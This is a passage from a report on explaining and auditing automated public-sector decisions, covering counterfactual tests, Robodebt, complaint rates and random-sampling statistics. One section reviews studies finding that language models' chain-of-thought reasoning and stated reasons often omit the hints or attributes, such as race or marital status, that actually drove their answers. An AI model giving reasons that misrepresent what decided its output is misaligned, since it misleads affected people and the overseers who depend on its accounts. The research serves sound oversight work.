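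Contradictory pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset on 1,000 bank customers and treated four attributes as forbidden grounds: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They swapped these attributes between customers and left everything else unchanged. Swapping all four changed the result in 4.25 per cent of tests, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 per cent.

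If each pair has a 4.25 per cent chance of exposing a contradiction, the chance that *n* pairs all miss it is 0.9575 to the power of *n*. This falls below 1 per cent at 107 pairs. If the chance per pair is 0.27 per cent, it takes 1,704 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan say that 99 per cent confidence requires 160 and 2,555 pairs respectively, but at their rates those numbers give 99.9 per cent confidence. Other models and data would give other rates.

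An applicant cannot send an agency a hundred altered applications, and trying might be an offence. The agency can run thousands of altered cases on a test copy of the system, and so could an outside auditor with the same access. Le Merrer and Trédan also call for research into cryptographic methods that would prove an explanation true.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can produce both a decision and the reasons for it, but nothing in how it generates this text ensures that the reasons describe what led to the decision. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. An agency might want to store these steps as a record of how the model decided, but that record is accurate only if the steps are faithful to the process that produced the decision.

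In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this by adding hints about the answer, some of them wrong, to test questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a benefits office, an old note in the file calling the applicant unreliable could similarly change the decision without appearing in the reasons given.

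*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The applicant would normally receive the final answer, so the decision letter may leave out an influence that appears in the agency's record. This is a good reason to store the reasoning, and perhaps to let applicants ask for it. However, a keyword search cannot establish whether a text presents the hint as a reason or mentions it only in passing.

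Researchers disagree about how much tests with hints prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that, for some models, at least half of the reasoning texts that failed such a test counted as faithful by another measure. The paper attributes much of the failure to incomplete reasoning. When the models had more computing time to produce answers, the chance that at least one text mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out the hint because the sentences in a chain of thought mostly help them reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. The hint can still push the reasoning in one direction at each step.

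This distinction matters less to applicants than to researchers who want to know what reasoning texts are good for. A letter that truthfully cites an applicant's income but doesn't mention that nationality also counted leaves out the kind of information that matters under anti-discrimination law.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations help people predict what it will do in similar cases, but it also contains a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, it predicted yes and cited occupation as the main factor. The researchers then changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, and left the occupation as it was. The model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed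 at once, the example does not separate their effects.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve, because a short, tidy chain of thought may leave out most of the steps the model took. The Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, 2026). OpenAI has reported a similar change between two of its own models.

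One alternative is to translate the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe the numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model under study reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translation suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method supported this.

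The translations also contained false claims about the text the model was reading, at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a substantial rate. General themes were right more often than details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the translation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. This weakness is serious for public decisions because a statement of reasons depends on details such as someone's income or the date of a move. In December Lindsey wrote that it was increasingly urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but that tools which translate this activity into text were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An agency could use these tools to form suspicions, but would have to test those suspicions another way.

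### Tests an agency can run

An agency can test a model's explanations without understanding its inner workings. It can take a decided case, change only the factor given as decisive in the letter, and run the case again. For the applicant in North, whose letter gives the rent as the reason, staff can lower the rent from €900 to €700. The result changes to approval, so the rent did matter. If the result had stayed the same, the stated reason would have been either false or only one of several.

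Staff should also change factors that the letter does not mention. In this example, changing the postcode also leads to approval, although the letter did not mention postcode. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated version of this test for language models that decide on job, loan and university applications. It looks for factors that significantly shift decisions across many cases, then discards those that appear often enough in the models' reasoning. An agency would not find the remaining factors by reading explanations. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications, and an agency could build a similar collection without using anyone's personal data.

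Even an irrelevant change to a text can alter a language model's answer, so these tests need a control. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidate answers to factual questions and state what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. One model, for example, rejected a film and stated that its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. For the control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

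In one group of three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had this effect, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. In a second group of models, the difference was not statistically significant. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile the model had rejected than in one it had not mentioned. Without the control, some of that effect would have looked like proof that the stated reason was genuine. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints said something was missing when it was in the profile. This kind of error is much easier to check for, and an agency can do so in every letter by comparing the stated facts with the file.

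These tests assume that an unchanged case gives the same result each time. Rastogi checked this by repeating 1,264 cases without edits, with the models set to always pick the most likely next word, and no choice changed. Many chat products use settings that allow some randomness. With those settings, two identical applications may get different results, so an agency can attribute a changed result to a changed factor only if it repeats each version many times.

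An agency should therefore rerun a sample of stored cases regularly, particularly after an update. Because registers change, it has to keep the data as they were on the day of the decision, along with the version of the program or model and its settings. If an outside supplier runs the model, the contract has to guarantee access to old versions. Staff should compare the reasons as well as the results, because a language model may repeat a refusal but justify it differently. A rerun that matches in every detail confirms only that the system is consistent. The heating-allowance program, for example, would refuse the same 400 tenants again and give the same reason.

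## Do explanations lead people to challenge wrong decisions?

An explanation corrects a wrong decision only if the person who receives it notices the error, complains and wins. Many people drop out at each step. Experiments have found that explanations make people trust automated decisions more, which could discourage some justified complaints. Complaints can be a poor control even when they succeed. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government department demanded benefits back based on an unlawful estimate of people's income. A tribunal rejected the estimate in hundreds of cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

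### From error to correction

Governments that automate decisions rely heavily on complaints to find errors, and usually only the person affected will complain. University of Helsinki researchers read all the statements in the consultation on Finland's general legislation on automated decisions. They found that citizens' views were "conspicuously absent" and that the authorities did not really expect people to understand the technology (*Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*). The researchers ask how people can know when to complain if they don't understand how the agency reached its decision.

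The share of wrong decisions that complaints correct is the product of three rates:

share corrected = share of wronged people who notice the error × share of those who complain × share of those complaints that succeed

In the heating-allowance example, the agency wrongly refuses 4,000 households a year for scattered reasons, such as a register entry that still includes an adult son's wages. If 40 per cent of them notice the error, 25 per cent of those complain, and 60 per cent of the complaints succeed, then 1,600 households notice, 400 complain and 240 get the allowance. The other 3,760 refusals, or 94 per cent, remain uncorrected. The table compares this with the results of two improvements, also using assumed rates.

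| What the agency does | Notice | Complain | Succeed | Corrected, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the household's total income | 40% | 25% | 60% | 240 |
| Lists each person's income and its source | 80% | 25% | 60% | 480 |
| Also makes complaining easy and checks the evidence itself | 80% | 50% | 80% | 1,280 |

A better explanation mainly affects the first rate. If every household noticed the error and the other rates stayed at 25 and 60 per cent, complaints would still correct only 600 refusals. The last row shows why the complaints procedure matters as much as the letter. Someone who knows that the register is wrong may still not complain if complaining takes two hours on the phone, and may lose the complaint if the agency requires a document they cannot get.

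### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on explanations have tested whether an explanation makes people trust a decision or consider it fair. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared explaining an algorithm with making it accessible in two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The explanation had the larger effect on trust, and part of this effect extended to the human decision-maker. The results differed between the scenarios, so they may not hold for other kinds of decision.

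*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) again found that explanations increased trust, but found that access to the algorithm mattered too. FORRT's replication database entry, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on software that gives people recommendations when they use police services. The second had 1,005 participants and tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. Explanations of any kind strengthened trust, including trust shown in behaviour. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

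This is good news for an agency whose decisions are correct, but less so for a household it has wrongly refused. Some people may trust a decision because it comes with an explanation, and so not look for the error. Suppose that a friendlier letter raises the share of wronged households who notice the error from 40 to 60 per cent, but persuades some of them that the agency had its reasons, so only 15 per cent of those who notice complain. Complaints would then correct 216 refusals instead of 240. None of these experiments establishes whether this happens, because a rise in trust does not show whether people trust the right decisions.

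The opportunity to contest a decision also affects how fair people think the procedure is. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about automated loan decisions, varying the explanation, the human oversight and the opportunity to contest. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that, in this study, the opportunity to contest made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. People may value a real chance to contest a decision more than an assurance that an official oversees the system. But the study measured opinions about fairness, and people can approve of a way to contest decisions without ever using it themselves.

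Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers should judge explanations by their effect on people's right to contest, and that explanations should include why the organisation built and used the system as it did. A direct test would give some participants a wrong decision and others a correct one, along with the facts they need to tell the difference. A useful explanation would increase complaints from the first group and reduce them in the second, while one that reduced complaints in both would only be persuading people to accept the decision they were given.

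### How Robodebt produced debts

Many Australians on benefits have to report their income every fortnight, because the benefit falls as they earn more. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office. Before 2015 it found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated roughly 20,000 of them, often by asking the employer for details. Under the new scheme, DHS expected to deal with 783,000 cases in 2016–17. It stopped asking employers and left recipients to explain the discrepancies.

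If a recipient did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the earnings evenly over the period of employment. It compared each fortnight's share with the benefit paid for that fortnight and calculated a debt. The average is correct for someone with a steady wage but can be badly wrong for someone with irregular work.

In an invented example, a student earns $20,800 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at $1,600 each. She claims a benefit in the other 13 and truthfully reports no income for them. Her employer reports the whole year as one period of employment, so the software assumes she earned $800 every fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. DHS demands $4,550, although she owes nothing. A 10 per cent "recovery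 fee", which the system often added automatically, would bring the demand to $5,005.

The software worked as DHS intended, but the rule it applied was unlawful because the legislation based the benefit on income in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. DHS's analysis that year had also shown that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount an official worked out by hand, according to a summary of the later Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

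### What the letters explained

The first letter gave people the tax office's figure for their income and told them it differed from what they had reported. They had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income, or DHS would use the figure it had. Glenn (2017) investigated complaints about the system as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman and, in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, found the letters unclear and deficient. Until January 2017 the letters did not give the dedicated helpline number or mention that people could ask for more time. They also left out the most important fact, that DHS might average the annual figure and that this could increase the debt.

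One complainant, Mr S, was a security guard whose income depended on his shifts. DHS sent him a letter asking whether an annual income figure was correct. It was, so he accepted it online, and DHS demanded $3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his income, the debt fell to zero. Accepting the figure was a reasonable mistake, because he had no way of knowing that DHS would calculate the wrong debt from it.

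A better letter would not have been enough for Ms H, who already knew what was wrong. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. She had bank statements but no payslips, and the business had changed hands several times. When she asked whether the benefits office could contact the employer, staff told her that this was her responsibility. Her debt of $5,874.53 was eventually reduced to zero. Glenn points out that the tax office requires people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, while DHS was asking about income going back to 2010.

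Glenn lists five complainants whose debts fell from a combined $16,211 to $1,210 after DHS reassessed them. These cases show that complaining could help a great deal, but Glenn chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how wrong a typical debt was. At least one of the five, Ms D, still did not understand why her debt had gone down.

### Where officials remained involved

Robodebt was fully automated only for some people and some of the time. In the first stage, from July 2015, officers averaged the income themselves in a batch of 100,000 cases. The online system replaced most of this work in 2016. If someone ignored the letters, the software could calculate the debt and send the demand without an official examining the case. Officers still handled reassessment requests and evidence that the software could not accept.

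From February 2017 DHS passed more complicated cases to officers and required a manual step before it raised a debt calculated by averaging. According to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, DHS still used averaging for between about 52 and 66 per cent of debts in the three financial years from 2017–18. An official who has to apply an unlawful rule makes the same error as the software.

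Some officials noticed the problem but could do little about it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes an anonymous whistle-blower who said that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had provided earlier. These officers lacked the authority to overrule the output, and Palmiotto considers that authority necessary for real human involvement.

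### Why losing at the tribunal did not stop the scheme

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), an Australian judge's speech on the lessons of the scheme, gives figures for the tribunal's first level. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. Averaging therefore failed in 79 per cent of these cases, more than the 60 per cent assumed in the heating-allowance example.

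Very few of the people affected got that far. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, so there was one decision against averaging for every 880 people with a refund. At that rate, complaints would correct about five of the 4,000 wrongful refusals of the heating allowance. This comparison is rough because it leaves out two groups. Omitting people like Mr S, whose debts DHS corrected without a tribunal, makes the share of corrections look too low. Omitting people who had a debt but had not paid any of it makes the share look too high.

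Complaints to the Ombudsman were also rare. His office received 241 about these debts from November 2016 to January 2017, while DHS had sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people in 2016. That is about one complaint for every 525 people, although the periods do not match exactly. In DHS's 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of the 2,600 recipients did not respond to the first contact.

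The tribunal's first level heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had invited DHS to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions. DHS did not attend and, as Kyrou recounts, sent a submission that did not address two of the questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, DHS decided it had no grounds to appeal, and it did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases.

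An appeal by DHS would have taken the case to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 the internal recommendation on another ruling was not to challenge it, because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". DHS could cancel one person's debt and send the next person a demand calculated in the same way. Because each appellant saw only their own decision, none of them could tell how often DHS had lost.

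The rulings had little effect inside DHS either. The manager of its appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person per year, so the volume was probably manageable. DHS had no adequate procedure for picking out the rulings that affected thousands of other cases.

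### What the investigations found

Glenn's investigation in 2017 could have exposed the problem, but he concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information DHS had at the time. He mainly recommended clearer letters, a better website and more help. Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on these recommendations, so the government was explaining the debts better even though it had no right to calculate them this way.

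The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had concealed critical information from the Ombudsman about its 2014 legal advice and misrepresented what had happened since. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, found that one former official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled officers of the other department while the scheme was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by the remaining four.

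Individual challenges did help end the scheme once they reached a public court. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton sued in the Federal Court. DHS recalculated her debt within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, but the case led it to seek outside legal advice. That advice led to a September 2019 opinion from the Solicitor-General, who concluded that the method did not comply with the legislation. In November the government announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averaging. As well as paying refunds, it cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

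The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from people whom the demands had driven to despair, and knew of several who had died by suicide after receiving one. It criticised the tribunal, the Ombudsman's office and others as ineffective in hindering the scheme. Its chapter on automation described Robodebt as a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

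### Errors that complaints leave in place

Complaints reveal almost nothing about the 2,000 wrongful approvals of the heating allowance, because few people complain about being given money. An explanation might help an honest recipient notice a mistake, but they would then have to report an error that benefits them.

People also differ greatly in their ability to complain. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. DHS marked the files of vulnerable people, but it did so inconsistently and the markers often lapsed. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms G, learned of her debt a few days before giving birth. Her baby was then ill in hospital, and by the time she could deal with the debt, DHS had passed it to a collection agency.

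An average can hide such differences. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 wrongly refused households are too ill or overwhelmed to deal with letters, so only 10 per cent of them notice the error and 10 per cent of those complain. If 60 per cent of the complaints succeed, the agency corrects six of these 1,000 refusals. If it also corrects 234 of the other 3,000, the total is still 240. Glenn suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied, which would have covered people whom no complaints procedure reaches.

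Systematic errors are different, because complaints can reveal them easily but correct them slowly. The heating-allowance program wrongly refuses 400 tenants whose rent includes heating. If they complain and win at the original rates, 24 get the allowance and 376 do not. The chance that none succeeds, assuming each acts independently, is 0.94 to the power of 400, or less than one in a billion, so the agency will almost certainly receive evidence of the faulty rule in the first year. But if officials treat the 24 cases as separate mistakes, the program will refuse the same kind of tenant again the next year. The tribunal's decisions gave DHS the same kind of evidence.

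### The case for reasons

Even so, reasons help the individual in a way that the other safeguards do not. A household that sees the wrong income in its refusal letter can object the same day. A random check of 1 per cent of decisions would include about 40 of the 4,000 wrongly refused households, and the rest would gain nothing directly. An audit may get the rule changed months later, and the answer to a request for personal data may also come too late to help someone who has to pay for heating this winter.

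The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) still saw a role for individual challenges. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and plain-language information about how the process works. It also recommended giving access to the business rules and algorithms to independent experts, who can examine a method without having to dispute a debt of their own.

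The argument for giving reasons is therefore sound, but it does not justify leaving quality control to the people affected. Once an applicant has shown that a decision was wrong, the agency can find similar errors much more easily than the applicant can. When the first tenant wins, staff can search the year's decisions for every refusal with an empty "heating bill" field. Some of those households will have no heating costs, so an official has to look at each case. But the search will also find the other 399 tenants, who should not need to complain.

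## How should decisions be picked and checked at random?

Unlike complaints, random checks can reach wrongly refused households that never object and people who receive money by mistake. A few hundred checks a year can give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but they will often miss a faulty rule that affects one decision in 500. Checks also can't find an error that the checker makes too, however many are done.

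### Why chance matters

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks both suspicious cases and random ones, although an agency with few staff will be tempted to check only the suspicious ones. The IRS selects some tax returns that a scoring formula marks as likely to need a correction. A separate research programme draws about 15,000 returns a year at random and examines them almost line by line.

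Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, compared the two using random tax audits from 2006 to 2014. Because they already knew the result of each audit, they could simulate an agency that audits 600 returns a year and test different ways of choosing those returns. After each year, the simulated agency also had to estimate how much the average taxpayer had under-reported.

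| How the agency picks returns | Tax recovered | Audits that changed less than $200 | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted under-reporting | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| The same, with about 10% picked at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |

Risk-based selection recovered more than three times as much money and audited fewer honest taxpayers. But its estimate was off because the agency almost never audits returns that the model rates as low-risk, so it rarely learns when those ratings are wrong. Choosing even a small share of audits at random reduced this problem considerably.

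These audits checked for mistakes by taxpayers, but a check on automated decisions must also find mistakes by the agency, which makes random selection more important. A risk score for the heating allowance would probably measure the likelihood of undeclared income, because that is what past investigations have found. It would not single out the 400 tenants whose rent includes heating, since the program refused them exactly as its designers intended. A random draw includes such tenants in proportion to their number, even if nobody has thought of them as a risk.

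### How many checks it takes to find a faulty rule

Suppose that a share *p* of all decisions contains a certain error. A decision picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such decisions are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the error at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The mistaken rule about heating bills affects 400 of 200,000 decisions, so *p* is 0.2 per cent. The middle column of the table applies the formula. The last column assumes that the checker notices the error in 40 per cent of affected decisions, so it replaces *p* with 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per cent.

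| Decisions checked | Chance of meeting the error | Chance of noticing it, at 40% per case |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45% | 21% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 99.97% | 96% |

The last row shows a 2 per cent sample, the rate at which German tax offices make random checks. As a rule of thumb, an agency needs about 3/*p* checks for a 95 per cent chance that its sample will include an error. By the same rule, if 300 checks find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 per cent, which would be 2,000 heating-allowance decisions a year.

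Checkers can also find errors without recognising the faulty rule behind them. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 8 of the tenants, along with 80 scattered wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful approvals. If the checkers record only "wrong refusal", their records won't distinguish the eight from the other 80. The checkers need to note the cause of each error and the condition in the program that produced it, so that someone can see that eight refusals came from the same empty field.

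The last column of the table also assumes, optimistically, that the checker has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing the error in each case. That may be realistic for a tired official who skims some files, but not for one who has misunderstood the law. Suppose the checking team has a 40 per cent chance of reading section 3 correctly, and otherwise believes, like the programmers, that an applicant must have a separate heating bill. A team that reads the law correctly will notice every affected case it meets, while a team that misreads it will approve them all. The chance of discovery is then 0.4 × 45 = 18 per cent with 300 checks and 40 per cent with 4,000, and checking all 200,000 decisions would not raise it further.

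Checkers usually learn the rules from the same manual that the programmers used, so there is a serious risk that they will miss errors in the manual. The agency should have them work from the legislation and the relevant court rulings, and include some checkers who had no part in writing the manual.

### Estimating the error rate

Random checks also let an agency estimate how many of its decisions are wrong. For a rate *p* and *n* checks, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is approximately:

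± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the heating-allowance example, 6,400 decisions, or 3.2 per cent, are wrong. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 300 checks, 0.9 with 1,500 and 0.5 with 4,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks give about as precise an estimate for a large agency as for a small one. The formula becomes unreliable for very rare errors, so statisticians use exact methods instead.

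A sample large enough to estimate an overall error rate can be far too small to find a particular fault. Under US federal guidance from 2018, agencies were to estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points, although later guidance gave them more discretion. The heating-allowance agency could meet that standard with about 130 checks, but those checks would have only a 23 per cent chance of including any of the 400 tenants.

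The estimate will also be too low if the checkers miss errors. If they notice 40 per cent of errors, they will report a rate of about 1.3 per cent instead of 3.2, and a bigger sample will only make the wrong figure look more precise. The agency can measure the share they notice by slipping in test cases with known errors. If the checkers notice 20 of 50, it can divide their reported rate by 0.4, provided the test errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

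### Checking small groups more heavily

An agency can improve its chances by dividing decisions into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose that 40,000 of the 200,000 heating-allowance decisions are refusals. The 400 tenants then make up 1 per cent of refusals, and a random sample of 300 refusals has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A random sample of all decisions would need 1,500 checks to have the same chance.

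Checking only refusals would miss every wrongful approval, so the agency might check 150 decisions of each type. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the tenants is still 78 per cent. Suppose that the checkers find 16 wrongful refusals and 2 wrongful approvals. Refusals make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all decisions, so the agency should weight the results. Each sampled refusal represents 267 decisions (40,000/150) and each sampled approval represents 1,067 (160,000/150). The estimate is therefore 16 × 267 + 2 × 1,067, or about 6,400 wrong decisions, which is 3.2 per cent of the total. The unweighted figure of 18 out of 300, or 6 per cent, would be too high.

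The same method protects small groups of people. If 1,000 applicants have a legal guardian, a simple random sample of 1,500 decisions will include only seven or eight of them, too few to show how the program treats them. The agency can require the sample to include at least 100. But it can only create groups it has thought of, so every decision, including those in no special group, must keep some chance of selection.

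An agency can give cases different chances of selection according to their risk, as long as it knows each chance and none is zero. Henderson and colleagues developed a method that picks tax returns with a higher predicted adjustment more often, then divides each result by the return's probability of selection. A return with a 1 in 10 chance thus counts as ten returns. The method recovered $41.5 million, nearly as much as pure risk-based selection, and its estimates were off by 0.4 per cent on average. However, individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample. An agency that mainly wants a reliable error rate should therefore keep a larger random share than one that mainly wants to recover money.

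### What the checker should examine

Most wrong decisions will pass a check that only recalculates the result from the data in the file, because the error is usually in the data, such as an outdated register entry. The checker therefore has to compare the file with other evidence and sometimes contact the applicant. If a tenant's "heating bill" field is empty, for example, the checker has to ask who pays for the heating. At two hours a case, 1,500 checks take 3,000 hours, or about a year's work for two officials.

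What counts as an error matters as much as the effort put into checking. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, judges decide appeals about veterans' benefits, and staff attorneys check a random sample of draft decisions. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, describes how the board sampled about 300 drafts a month, which was meant to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points each month and 1.5 over a year. Out of respect for the judges' discretion, the attorneys looked only for errors that the board considered "undebatable". For appeals under its newer procedure, the board reported 91.9 per cent accuracy in 2022.

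Veterans who disagree with the board can go to a court, which sent back, at least in part, more than 80 per cent of the cases it received between 2019 and 2022. The two figures are not directly comparable, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the court does not see a random sample. About three quarters of the reasons for sending cases back also concerned inadequate explanations, which do not prove that the outcome was wrong. Still, a check limited to undebatable errors will pass many decisions that a court would send back. When decisions are automated, the agency has no judge's discretion to respect, so it can define an error more broadly, as any result or reason that would not survive an appeal.

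A check should also lead to a correction. The board's judges could decide for themselves whether to fix an error, and Curda found that the board did not track whether they did. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years she examined. *Quality review of mass adjudication*, a study by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), reports that staff had reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of drafts for nearly 15 years. Ho and Marcus, two of the study's researchers, later concluded in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of performance.

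### Deciding before seeing the machine's result

A checker who sees the program's decision first may simply agree with it. Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on people to supervise government algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, and compared them with research on how people behave. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect.

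One problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and look less carefully at other evidence. In studies that Green cites, this bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Explanations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People who overrule an algorithm often do so badly. US judges frequently detained defendants who were recommended for release on the basis of a risk score, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

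Green writes about people who oversee a decision at the moment an algorithm makes it, and his evidence comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Someone who checks a benefit decision later has more time and can often establish the facts, but is just as tempted to agree with the result if it is on the screen. One promising remedy Green mentions is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

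Random checks are easy to do blind. The official receives the application, the evidence and the legislation, records a decision with reasons, and only then sees what the program decided. Refusals and approvals should be mixed, since an official who receives only refusals already knows the result. Blind re-examination takes longer than reading a finished decision, but it is more feasible for an agency that checks 1,500 cases than for one that wants an official to supervise all 200,000.

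When the official and the program disagree, either may be wrong, so a second official should resolve the disagreement without knowing which answer came from the program. The agency should also have two officials decide some cases independently. If they disagree with each other in 4 per cent of cases and with the program in 5 per cent, most of the disagreement with the program probably comes from unclear law or evidence and would exist without automation.

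### Two ways to compare people and machines

Olsen and colleagues, who want AI to meet the same standard of explanation as human officials, propose two procedures that build such comparisons into daily work. In one, the agency randomly assigns cases so that an algorithm drafts, for example, 80 per cent of the decisions and caseworkers draft the other 20 per cent from scratch. A caseworker finalises every decision, and the algorithm then learns from all of them. The caseworkers' drafts are meant to prevent a feedback loop in which the algorithm learns only from decisions it drafted and keeps repeating old practice. Caseworkers can respond to new circumstances, which allows the interpretation of the law to develop.

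Their other proposal is the "administrative Turing test". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine could be said to think if a judge exchanging written messages with it and with a person could not tell them apart. In the administrative version, a caseworker and the algorithm each draft a decision in perhaps 10 per cent of cases. Another caseworker, who does not know who wrote which draft, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. A standard format makes it harder to guess the author from the style.

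Both proposals assume that an official signs every decision, so neither can be applied to full automation as it stands. An agency could adapt them by letting the program decide most cases alone and applying the procedure only to the random share. The two would then differ greatly in what they could find. With an 80/20 split of the heating-allowance cases, the program would decide 160,000 and officials 40,000, and the agency could compare their refusal rates. The mistaken rule about tenants raises the program's refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points. But when about 20 per cent of cases are refused, chance alone can produce a difference of more than 0.4 points between groups of these sizes, so the comparison would not reliably reveal the rule, even with 40,000 human decisions.

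The Turing test is much more sensitive because it compares two decisions in the same case. A 10 per cent sample would contain about 40 of the tenants, and a caseworker who read the law correctly would write a draft that contradicted the program's. The test's weakness is that the judge chooses the more convincing draft. A language model can write a persuasive refusal on the wrong legal basis, and if the human drafter and the judge have both learned the agency's mistaken rule, the program will pass. The judge should therefore have to check each draft against the evidence and the legislation, and be free to reject both.

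### Could a second AI system check every case?

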